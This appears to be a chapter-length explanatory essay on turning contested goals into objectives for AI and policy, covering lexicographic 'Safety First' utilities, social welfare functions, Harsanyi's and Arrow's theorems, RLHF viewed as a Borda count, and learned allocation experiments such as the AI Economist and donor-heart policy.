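Another goal violates continuity. Suppose a regulator thinks that no profit justifies any risk of an AI catastrophe. The regulator prefers a certain profit of $2 billion to a certain $1 billion, and prefers either to catastrophe. Continuity requires some gamble between $2 billion and catastrophe to be exactly as good as the certain $1 billion. But the gamble is better if the chance of catastrophe is zero and worse if the chance is anything above zero, so no gamble is exactly as good.

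A very large penalty doesn't solve this. Suppose the two profits have utilities of 2 and 1, and catastrophe has a utility of minus one million. The gamble has a higher expected utility than the certain $1 billion whenever the chance of catastrophe is below about one in a million. A larger finite penalty lowers that threshold but never removes it. A penalty of minus infinity removes it, but then a one-in-a-billion risk and a 99 per cent risk both score minus infinity, so the regulator can't use the score to rank them.

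The way out is to use two numbers. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a ranking that satisfies the other three axioms, but perhaps not continuity, can still be scored by expected utility if each utility is a list of numbers. The lists are compared *lexicographically*, like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that two numbers are enough for the regulator's rule, which they call "Safety First". A safe outcome scores 0 followed by its ordinary utility, and catastrophe scores (−1, 0). A plan's score is the average over its possible outcomes:

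| Plan | Chance of catastrophe | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Certain $1.5 billion | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gamble on $2 billion | One in a million | −0.000001 | 1.999998 |

The gamble comes last on the first number, and the $1.5 billion plan wins on the second. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to decisions made in steps and show that much of the usual theory still holds. In particular, there is always a rule for acting that is best from every starting point and needs no random choices.

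A constraint is the more familiar way to write such a rule, but Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages break independence as well as continuity. Suppose an agency wants the highest dividend subject to an average of at least five safety inspections a year. Plan P has five inspections and pays $10, while plan Q has four and pays $20, so the agency chooses P. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agency carries out its chosen plan or a third plan, with six inspections and no dividend. Choosing P gives an average of 5.5 inspections and $5, while choosing Q gives five inspections and $10. Both meet the minimum, so the agency now prefers Q. Mixing the same third plan into both options has reversed its preference, which independence rules out.

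A lexicographic rule that puts safety first has a serious drawback, because any difference in risk, however small, outweighs any difference in benefit. Two real plans for a data centre will almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the dividend would almost never affect the choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving a shutdown instruction lexicographic priority over an AI system's task, but notes that a strict rule against killing might stop the system from driving at all.

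The obvious fix is to treat small differences in risk as ties, but this can make the ranking cyclic. Suppose three plans carry risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in a billion and pay $1, $2 and $3, and we ignore differences in risk of up to one in a billion. The second plan beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, so the ranking isn't transitive. Setting tolerances is also hard in practice. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises earlier lexicographic learning methods because engineers must repeatedly tune the thresholds to the scale of each reward. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that their approach suits only goals that people can't trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon.

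### Richer descriptions of outcomes

Most of these failures disappear if we describe outcomes in enough detail. Given a finite list of plans and a complete, transitive ranking of them, we can number the plans from the bottom up. Matching regions can score 1 and mismatched regions 0. The Safety First ranking of ten plans fits on a scale from 1 to 10, although averaging those numbers over lotteries would give the wrong answers. With a continuous range of risks and profits, no single number can reproduce a lexicographic ranking. Still, defenders of optimisation are right that a single number can represent almost any consistent ranking.

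This helps very little with writing the function down, because we can fill in the numbers only after we have ranked the plans. The same is true of the function that awards a point for whatever Sanders's commissioners would choose.

The amount of detail is also a problem. If each of the 50 US states chose between human panels and software, there would be more than a quadrillion possible combinations. The consistency rule is still easy to write, because we only need to keep track of the first state's choice. But when someone complains that a decision was unfair, we may not know beforehand which facts matter, because they may raise one that nobody thought to record.

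Abel and colleagues prove that a goal may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both, so the designer has to know where the agent will operate. Skalse and Abate find the same difficulty with goals about what *could* happen, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". An oversight rule that people must always be able to stop a system has this form. In a familiar environment, an engineer could list every situation in which people can still stop the system and penalise all the others. But no ordinary reward expresses the rule in every environment, so the engineer would have to make a new list for each one, doing most of the work the objective was supposed to do.

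Describing outcomes in more detail can also make the axioms empty. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A seems inconsistent. But if she counts "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes, she has broken no axiom. If we allow every such redescription, any behaviour maximises something. Philosophers face a similar choice about which redescriptions to allow when they try to recast moral rules as maximisation.

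Even when a goal satisfies all five axioms, someone has to supply the numbers. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier complaint that it is hard to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". A household robot needs such figures, and so would a planner scoring a data centre.

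## Benefit-sharing as a social welfare function

Money is already measured in numbers, but each person receives their own amount, and optimisation needs one score for everyone together. A social welfare function provides that score. John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* credits Abram Bergson with a permissive definition, under which it can be any mathematical function of economic and social conditions, in whatever form a person's own ethical or political values suggest. In practice, a few forms are common.

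### The sum, the minimum and the product

Suppose a country has three groups of equal size: investors in AI companies, people who work with AI, and people who have lost their jobs to it. The government can share AI revenue in one of three ways. The table shows each person's yearly gain in thousands of dollars. We assume that heavier taxes discourage some people from working and investing, so the total gain falls as the shares become more equal.

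| Plan | Investors | Workers | Displaced workers | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 10 | 150 | 40,000 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 30 | 135 | 81,000 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 38 | 118 | 60,800 | 38 |

If xᵢ is what person i gets, the last three columns are three social welfare functions:

- The *sum*, W = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, which is highest under Plan A.
- The *Nash product*, W = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ, which is highest under Plan B. The mathematician John Nash used it in his theory of bargaining.
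- The *minimum*, W = min(x₁, …, xₙ), which is highest under Plan C. Economists call the rule of maximising it *maximin*.

The product depends on proportional changes in what each group gets. Moving from A to B cuts what the investors get by 40 per cent but triples what the displaced workers get, so the product roughly doubles.

A family of functions that economists associate with Anthony Atkinson joins all three:

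W = (x₁^(1−ε) + x₂^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) / (1 − ε)

The parameter ε (epsilon) measures how much the planner dislikes inequality. When ε is 0, the formula is the sum of the shares. When ε is 1, it would divide by zero, so economists add up the logarithms of the shares instead, which ranks plans exactly as the product of the shares does. As ε grows without limit, the ranking approaches one based on the smallest share alone.

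Under Plan A, an investor gets ten times as much as a displaced worker. With ε at 0, an extra dollar counts the same whoever gets it. With ε at 1, it counts ten times as much going to the displaced worker as to the investor, and with ε at 2, a hundred times as much. Plan A is best when ε is below about 0.36, Plan C when it is above about 3.4, and Plan B in between. A planner with ε at 0.5 values a dollar to the worker about three times as much as a dollar to the investor, and a planner with ε at 3 values it a thousand times as much, but both would choose Plan B.

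### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians think we should produce the greatest total well-being. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding-up for granted. Harsanyi gave an argument for it with three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so each person has a utility function uᵢ.
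2. The planner's ranking of the same lotteries, made on society's behalf, satisfies the axioms too, so the planner has a utility function W.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

It follows that W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, perhaps with a constant added.

An example with two people shows why. Option X gives Ana a utility of 1 and Ben 0, option Y gives Ana 0 and Ben 1, and option Z gives each of them a half. A coin toss between X and Y gives each of them an expected utility of a half, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z. The third premise then makes the planner indifferent too. The second premise makes the planner's score for the toss the average of the scores for X and Y, so Z must score halfway between them. Repeating this with other odds and options shows that W rises in a straight line with each person's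 utility. The Nash product violates this condition because it scores X and Y at 0 and Z at a quarter.

Harsanyi needs a slightly stronger third premise to make all the weights positive: the planner prefers an option if some people prefer it to the alternative and nobody prefers the alternative. Making the weights equal requires impartiality between people and a common scale for their utilities.

Anyone who thinks Z is better than the toss because the toss always leaves somebody with nothing has to reject the second or third premise. The second premise also implies that if X and Y are equally good, tossing a coin for the prize is no better than handing it to Ana, yet many people think the toss is fairer.

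Amartya Sen raised a different objection, to what the conclusion means rather than to the premises. The utilities in the theorem only represent how people choose between gambles, and they may not measure well-being. Suppose the figures in the table measure well-being, and everyone is cautious enough to find a certain 25 as good as a coin toss between 100 and nothing. Taking the square root of well-being as utility fits that preference, since √25 is 5 and the average of √100 and 0 is also 5. Adding up the square roots gives 19.5 for Plan A, 19.9 for B and 18.8 for C. The planner satisfies every premise and chooses B, although A has the most total well-being. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports adding up utilities, and utilitarians need a further argument that those utilities measure well-being. They can reasonably reply that choices between gambles are the best evidence we have of how much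 outcomes matter to people, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

The weights raise the problem of comparing different people's well-being. The units of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can multiply the displaced workers' figures by ten without changing their preferences. The sums become 240, 405 and 460, and Plan C now has the highest sum instead of Plan A. Plan B still has the highest product, because every plan's product has grown tenfold. Adding 50 to the displaced workers' original figures also leaves their preferences unchanged, but it gives Plan A the highest product while the ranking by sum stays the same. A planner who uses any of these functions has to decide what counts as equal well-being, or as zero well-being, for different people.

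Ng notes in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that many modern economists reject comparisons of utility between people, though we need them to answer questions of distribution. Ng thinks we can make them, partly by using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a common unit. Most applied work compares incomes instead, which is easier but in effect assumes that a dollar means the same to any two people with equal incomes.

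### Tax rates from a simulated economy

The table had only three plans, but a real government has to search a huge number of possible tax schedules while people change how they work in response. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning for both the search and the response. In their simulation, four or ten software agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The agents differ in building skill, and each learns to maximise its own utility, which rises with coins along the same curve as Atkinson's and falls with labour. A planner, also a neural network, sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years. The revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

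Zheng and colleagues trained the planner separately on two social welfare functions. One was the average of the agents' utilities, weighted towards those with low pre-tax incomes. The other was equality multiplied by productivity. Equality depends on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything.

As a check, they first tried a simpler economy in which everyone makes one decision. The planner's taxes there almost matched those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal in that setting. In the larger economy with four agents, the planner beat Saez's formula by over 8 per cent on weighted utility and over 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. The planner achieved these gains even though high earners learned to avoid tax by bunching their income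 into certain years. In an earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), the learned taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent compared with no taxes.

The simulation also shows that the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare function. Saez's taxes always beat a simplified version of US federal taxes on weighted utility, but often lost to them on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking depends on people responding only in the ways the model includes. The simulated agents cannot emigrate or lobby, for example.

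Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep mechanism design* that the planner's marginal tax rates exceeded 50 per cent at every income and reached 80 per cent for lower earners, rates that few governments would consider. The objective also leaves out ownership and consent. The simulated economy has builders and gatherers but no shareholders or employers, and nobody votes on the planner. Zheng and colleagues describe their work as a first step that is not ready for real policy.

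### Votes as the objective

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tried to avoid choosing a social welfare function by letting players vote. Groups of four played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received identical amounts of 2 to 10 coins each. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a "referee" shared it out.

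Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the three others put in both of their 2. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the researchers' three standard rules divide it differently:

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

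Each rule can cause problems. Equal shares encourage people to contribute nothing and live off what others contribute. The libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example gets back half of what they put in, and rich players in the experiment were slow to contribute.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then trained a referee to win as many of the imitators' votes as possible. To test it, they had new people play under two referees and vote for one. The trained referee won 66.2 per cent of votes against a strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against a libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against a liberal egalitarian rule. It rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their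 coins. When the starting coins were most unequal, its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared. It also won 63.3 per cent of votes against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

It mattered that the simulated players imitated real people. Koster and colleagues trained another referee on simulated players that only maximised their own winnings. When starting coins were unequal, this referee paid mainly the three poorer players, who hold a majority. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2 per cent of people preferred the referee trained on human behaviour.

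Maximising votes still requires choosing a function, because one person, one vote and majority rule is itself a way of combining preferences. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that maximising votes could let a majority exploit a minority, and suggest adding protections to the objective. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the word "democratic" because, they argue, people in a democracy also organise, choose leaders and change their minds through deliberation. The players could approve one of two referees, but they had no say over who started with 10 coins or what else was on the ballot. Koster and colleagues do not propose "AI government", and think elected people should keep control of implementing policies.

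Some of the same researchers later returned to maximising a sum. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI planner to hand out money from a shared pool in a way that maximised the players' total takings. Each player could keep all the money or return some of it, and the returned money grew by 40 per cent. In an experiment with 640 people, groups under the planner earned about 150 per cent more than groups under the best standard rule, which gave players money in proportion to what they had returned. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 against just under 0.4. The planner succeeded by being generous when the pool was full and by cutting off players who kept everything, but only briefly, so that they could recover.

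Maximising the sum also produced more equality in this game, because a player with nothing could not put anything back. This effect would not help people whose work AI had made unnecessary to production. The researchers also built a simpler rule that imitated the planner and that people could understand. Players liked it better, but an objective made of total takings would not reflect that preference. Players could not talk, bargain or set up their own rules. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends this approach to players connected in a network, and also turns the learned policy into simpler rules that people can inspect.

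### Language models as allocators

A developer could also skip the special training and ask a language model to divide things up. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all of which labs have since superseded. Each model handed out question-answering and maths tasks to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. The tasks stood for job opportunities, and the score was:

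(1 − Gini coefficient of the tasks) × (correct answers ÷ cost)

Shi and colleagues chose to multiply so that a model couldn't score well by pursuing fairness or efficiency alone.

The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 30.1, and GPT-5 came last with 18.0. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour efficiency and produce severe inequality as a result. The simple rule of giving each task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.5, better than every model. Choosing recipients at random scored 27.6, better than 15 of the 20 models. Favouring the most efficient recipients scored 31.2, also better than every model, despite a fairness score of 0.25 out of 1. The formula therefore failed to do what Shi and colleagues chose it for, since a very unequal strategy came second overall.

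The models' fairness was also easy to change. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning cut its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45, while threatening models with penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average. The benchmark counts more tasks as more welfare, though an employee who already has too much work may not benefit from more. The recipients couldn't refuse a task or ask for better terms.

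### When there is enough to share

All these experiments begin with something to divide. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to be to pay for a large public transfer, using 11 per cent of GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each American adult, as the yardstick. The threshold is:

γ* = [ b / (Θ × (1 − c) × K) ]^σ

Here γ* is how many times more productive AI must make the automatable tasks than earlier automation did, and b is the transfer as a share of GDP. Θ is the share of AI's capital income that the public captures, through taxes, ownership or otherwise, and c is the share lost to running and compliance costs. K combines the share of tasks that machines can do, general productivity and the amount of capital in the economy. The exponent σ, which Nayebi sets at 0.66, measures how easily some tasks can substitute for others.

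With Θ at about 15 per cent, roughly what US corporate taxes collect, and c at 60 per cent, the threshold is 5.6. Raising Θ to 33 per cent lowers it to 3.2. Further increases help less. By the same formula, a Θ of 50 per cent, which Sanders's bill might roughly achieve, gives about 2.5. Concentrated markets also lower the threshold, because monopoly profits give governments more to tax. Nayebi stresses that this is not an argument for monopoly, since the model leaves out consumers' losses and the bargaining power of workers and customers.

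Nayebi's model assumes that people should share the gains widely, as the paper acknowledges: "The equations do not establish that premise." The equations also don't determine who should receive the money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue for the premise on grounds that include human rights, the luck of where people are born and the shared stock of knowledge behind any invention. They conclude that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. On that view, a social welfare function that covers only Americans leaves out most of the people it should include. If the $350 billion a year that Sanders hopes for were divided among everyone in the world, each person would receive a little over $40 a year.

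### Choosing the function

A sceptic could say that the groups have to settle their real disagreement before the mathematics can start. The three groups in the example agree on the arithmetic, but the investors do best under Plan A, the workers under Plan B and the displaced workers under Plan C. The sum favours Plan A, the product Plan B and the minimum Plan C, so asking the groups to agree on a function first is the same as asking them to agree on a plan.

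Defenders of formulas can reply that people who avoid them still make the trade-off, but less visibly. A minister who chooses Plan A has acted as if ε were below 0.36. She should be able to explain why a dollar for a displaced worker counts for less than about 2.3 times as much as a dollar for an investor who gets ten times more. Writing the function down also separates ethical questions from factual ones. Economists can study whether equal shares would really cut the total to 118, and their answer might settle what had seemed to be a disagreement about fairness. Ruan, a researcher at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, makes a similar point in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), arguing that formal models should "follow, rather than conceal" the choices about values.

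The experiments give this reply some support. Shi and colleagues published their formula and results, so anyone can see that the formula rewards a very unequal strategy. Zheng and colleagues published two objectives, which lets anyone compare how taxes perform under each. But a published objective can still produce an opaque policy, and Zheng and colleagues say they cannot give an intuitive explanation of their planner's tax schedules.

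Writing down a formula also opens debate only about what the formula includes. Suppose the displaced workers get $30,000 a year under Plan B, either as dividends on shares they own and can vote, or as a voluntary payment from the companies. Every function in this section gives the two arrangements the same score. A planner could lower the second score for the risk that the companies stop paying, but if the companies were perfectly reliable, the scores would be equal again, and a displaced worker might still want the shares.

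## Combining conflicting judgements into one objective

Groups that can't agree on a welfare function could vote on the plans instead. Suppose a country must spend its AI revenue on a cash dividend, public services or an AI safety fund. Displaced workers, employed workers and investors each make up a third of the voters.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | Cash | Services | Safety fund |
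| Employed workers | Services | Safety fund | Cash |
| Investors | Safety fund | Cash | Services |

Displaced workers and investors prefer cash to services, both groups of workers prefer services to the safety fund, and employed workers and investors prefer the safety fund to cash. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. Scores can represent each group's ranking but not the majority's preferences, because cash would have to score higher than services, services higher than the safety fund, and the safety fund higher than cash.

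The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century. They give whoever sets the agenda a lot of power. If the chair holds a vote between cash and services and then puts the winner against the safety fund, the safety fund wins. If the chair starts with services against the safety fund and then puts the winner against cash, cash wins.

### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a cleverer voting rule would avoid the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings into a ranking for the group. In their modern form, his conditions are:

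1. The rule works however people rank the options.
2. The group's ranking covers every option and contains no cycles.
3. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
4. The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on where they put C.
5. No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of voters. Majority voting fails the second. The theorem rules out a general method that meets the conditions for every group, but one can still write down a ranking for a particular group.

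Each way of avoiding this problem has a drawback. We can give up the first condition if we know that people's rankings have a certain shape. For example, if the options are dividends of $500, $1,000 and $1,500, and everyone likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting produces no cycles. But no ordering of cash, services and safety gives the three groups' rankings this shape.

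The *Borda count* gives up the fourth condition. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last. Suppose three voters out of five prefer cash to services, so cash wins a straight vote. Then someone adds a third option, the same services run by a contractor, which all five voters find slightly worse than the original. Three voters now rank cash first, services second and the contractor third, while two rank services first, the contractor second and cash third. Cash gets six points and services get seven, so services win even though no voter has changed their mind about cash and services.

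A *maximal lottery* gives up a fixed ranking and picks an option at random, with the chances set so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in a majority vote. In the cycle above, each option gets a one-in-three chance. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, prefers to leave some pairs of options unranked, which also gives up the second condition.

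Arrow's rules also use only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. Eckersley suggests that the theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because they might be able to compare how much different people care. The sum and the minimum require such comparisons. The product doesn't, but it still requires a measure of how strongly each person feels, relative to a zero point. In the most common way of training language models on human judgements, people aren't asked how strongly they feel.

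### RLHF as a voting rule

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They pool the choices and fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, is:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The formula gives each answer the same score whoever is judging, so it treats disagreement between judges as noise.

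Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that this amounts to a Borda count. With unlimited comparisons and unrestricted scores, r ranks the answers by how often a random person prefers them to a random alternative. This is because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted win rate equal its actual win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

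Ernst Zermelo knew a version of this result long before language models existed, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2023. In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues found a worse problem with scores that are a weighted sum of fixed features, as in some simple reward models. The fitted model can rank B above A even if everyone prefers A, because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once and may rank a unanimous pair wrongly to fit the others. By the time of Halpern and colleagues' survey in June 2026, researchers had extended this result to richer models.

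The rule can also disadvantage minorities. Suppose 70 people out of 100 prefer short answers about their benefits by 1 unit of utility. The other 30 find official language hard to follow and prefer long answers by 10 units. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone in the majority picks the short answer 73 per cent of the time, and someone in the minority almost always picks the long one. Short answers therefore win 51.2 per cent of the pooled comparisons and get the higher score, even though they would bring a total of 70 units of utility and long answers would bring 300. This happens because the probability of picking an answer cannot exceed 100 per cent, so very strong preferences count for little more than fairly strong ones.

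Training can then magnify the small gap of 0.047 between the two scores. It multiplies the odds of a short answer by e^(β × 0.047), where β sets how strongly the developers push towards high scores. With β at 100, a model that initially gave both kinds of answer equally often would give short ones about 99 per cent of the time.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because populations with different strengths of preference could produce the same pooled percentages. But Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. Developers could then maximise whichever welfare function they chose. So some of the harm to minorities comes from what developers record, and no theorem makes it unavoidable.

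The Borda count also has the advantage of favouring answers that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. But it is sensitive to near-copies, as in the contractor example above. Language models often produce paraphrases, so an answer's score can depend on how many versions of it are in the sample. Developers can give less weight to large groups of similar answers, but they have to decide when two answers count as the same.

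A chatbot doesn't always need to give a single answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes three alternatives: covering the range of views that people hold, following a view that the user specifies, and giving each view as often as it occurs in a population. With the third, a model can match the population overall and still misrepresent the groups within it. In the paper's example, two groups of equal size pick option A 80 per cent and 20 per cent of the time, and a model reverses the two figures but still gets the overall 50 per cent right. A government, unlike a chatbot, has to set one budget for everyone.

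### The impact vector

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, are more hopeful about reaching a single decision. They assume that we can describe every option by a list of features, and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. Person n's weights form a list θₙ. Each time the model chooses between two options, let α be the difference between their features and p the chance that the model picks the first. The model's *impact* is then:

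ψ = average over all choices of (p − ½) × α

Person n's welfare, relative to tossing a coin for every choice, is the sum of the entries of ψ, each multiplied by that person's weight on the corresponding feature. The list ψ therefore contains everything we need to know about the model to calculate its effect on anyone's welfare.

Suppose a model makes two equally common kinds of spending decision. In the first, the cash option brings two more units of money and three fewer units of safety than the alternative, so α is (2, −3). In the second, α is (1, −2). Ana values money at 3 a unit and doesn't care about safety. Ben values safety at 1 a unit and doesn't care about money. If the model always picks cash, ψ is (0.75, −1.25), so Ana gains 2.25 and Ben loses 1.25. Their combined gain is 1, the highest possible.

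By the main theorem, the impacts a model can have form a convex set with flat sides, so any blend of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Each impact inside the set corresponds to exactly one model, ignoring differences that never affect a choice. Impacts on the edge, such as always picking cash, need infinitely large parameters, but a model can get as close to them as we like. We can therefore choose the impact first and then work out the model. Finding the impact with the highest total welfare is a linear programme, which Dantzig's simplex method can solve.

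Limits on harm are easy to include. If we require that Ben must not lose, the best model picks cash in five-sixths of the first kind of decision and never in the second. Ben then breaks even, Ana gains 0.25, and the total falls from 1 to 0.25. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a limit always works like extra weight on the people it protects, so a planner who sets one is implicitly choosing weights. Here the limit is equivalent to counting Ben twice, which makes the first kind of decision a tie and makes cash the worse choice in the second.

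People might also lie about their preferences to get their way. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by lying. One family of strategyproof rules settles each decision by a vote in which support for an option never counts against it. A special case is *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random for each decision and does what they want. A single model can reproduce the average effects of random dictatorship, exactly or very nearly. But random dictatorship can be wasteful. With Ana and Ben, it amounts to a coin toss every time, so both end up with zero.

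RLHF is closely related to random dictatorship. If the model picks answers with the probabilities it has learned, its average effect is the same as picking a random annotator for each question and copying their choice. This is random dictatorship when annotators' choices contain no noise and the same people label every kind of question. When choices are noisy, annotators can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

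Wojtowicz and colleagues tried their method on four sets of real choices:

| What people chose between | Accuracy of linear utilities on new choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients needing a kidney | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Two chatbot answers | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Two recipients of donated food | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Two groups in a trolley problem | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

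The majority margin is the gap between the shares on the larger and smaller sides, so it is 1 when everyone agrees. Random dictatorship wastes more welfare when people split more evenly. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the loss as limited, but 41.8 per cent seems a lot to lose for the sake of honesty.

Among the 2,387 people in the chatbot data, maximising total welfare, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some worse off than random answers would have. Limits on harm removed these losses but lowered average welfare. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences, which made nearly everyone else worse off.

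### Testing the assumptions

Assuming linear utilities is less restrictive than it looks, because we can add features. If the tenth unit of money matters less than the first, we can include the square of the amount. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this, and squared features improved both measures of fit only for the kidney choices. Even there, ignoring them would have reduced welfare by only about 1 per cent. The trolley result is more worrying. The linear model was right 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. The squared version did worse still, so the linear model predicted poorly even though it did better than the alternatives.

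Extra features also don't help with preferences about how decisions fit together. Officials who want the North and South to have the same kind of appeal panel care about the two decisions together, but ψ averages over separate decisions. We could treat the two decisions as one, as before, but someone has to know in advance which decisions belong together.

The method must also estimate how strongly each person feels, and it does this from how consistently they choose. A careful person can therefore appear to care more than a hesitant one. In the kidney data, people changed their answers to 6.9 per cent of repeated questions. Adding up the utilities relies on Harsanyi's theorem, so it also requires comparing one person's units with another's, which is difficult.

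Then there is the list of people, which Wojtowicz and colleagues take as given. Some decisions change who will exist, such as how a health service funds fertility treatment. Eckersley describes a result by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that starts from four plausible claims:

- Some very happy population is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
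- Making everyone happier, and adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make things worse.
- For any happy group, we can add enough much less happy people that it would be at least as good for everyone to be equal at a level just above theirs.
- If two populations are the same size and equal within themselves, the happier one is better.

If everyone in the very happy population becomes a little happier and a huge number of people with lives barely worth living are added, the result isn't worse. Giving everyone the same welfare, just above the newcomers' level, doesn't make it worse either, and then making each life very slightly better is an improvement. The final population is therefore better than the original, but its lives are still barely worth living, which contradicts the first claim. No objective that ranks every population can respect all four claims. Most decisions about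 AI revenue don't raise the problem so sharply, but it shows that knowing everyone's utility wouldn't always be enough.

### Averaging weights for heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, come close to using this approach in practice. They wanted an objective for allocating donor hearts in the United States, where the current system is under review. Earlier studies asked people which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked which of two sets of results for the whole system was better, because they thought people should judge the results and the optimiser should be used to work out how to achieve them.

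They described results by six measures and again assumed linear utilities, partly to limit the number of questions. If we assume only that people want more of each good thing, finding the best result for just two people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of measures. With linear utilities, 26 respondents from academic communities needed about 40 questions each. The fitted weights then predicted 75.8 per cent of their answers to ten new questions each. Three language models, which also saw some respondents' written explanations, did no better than the weights.

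Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a policy to maximise the result. They compared it with the current rules in a simulation that used real records from April to December 2019:

| Measure | Average weight | Current rules | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
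| Patients who get a heart within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

On the averaged objective, the current rules got 66 per cent of the best score possible with perfect hindsight, and the trained policy got 95 per cent. The trained policy also did better than the current rules on every measure except distance. Always giving the heart to the patient with the most predicted life years to gain got 92 per cent, so asking people for their values added only three points, mostly by treating more disadvantaged patients.

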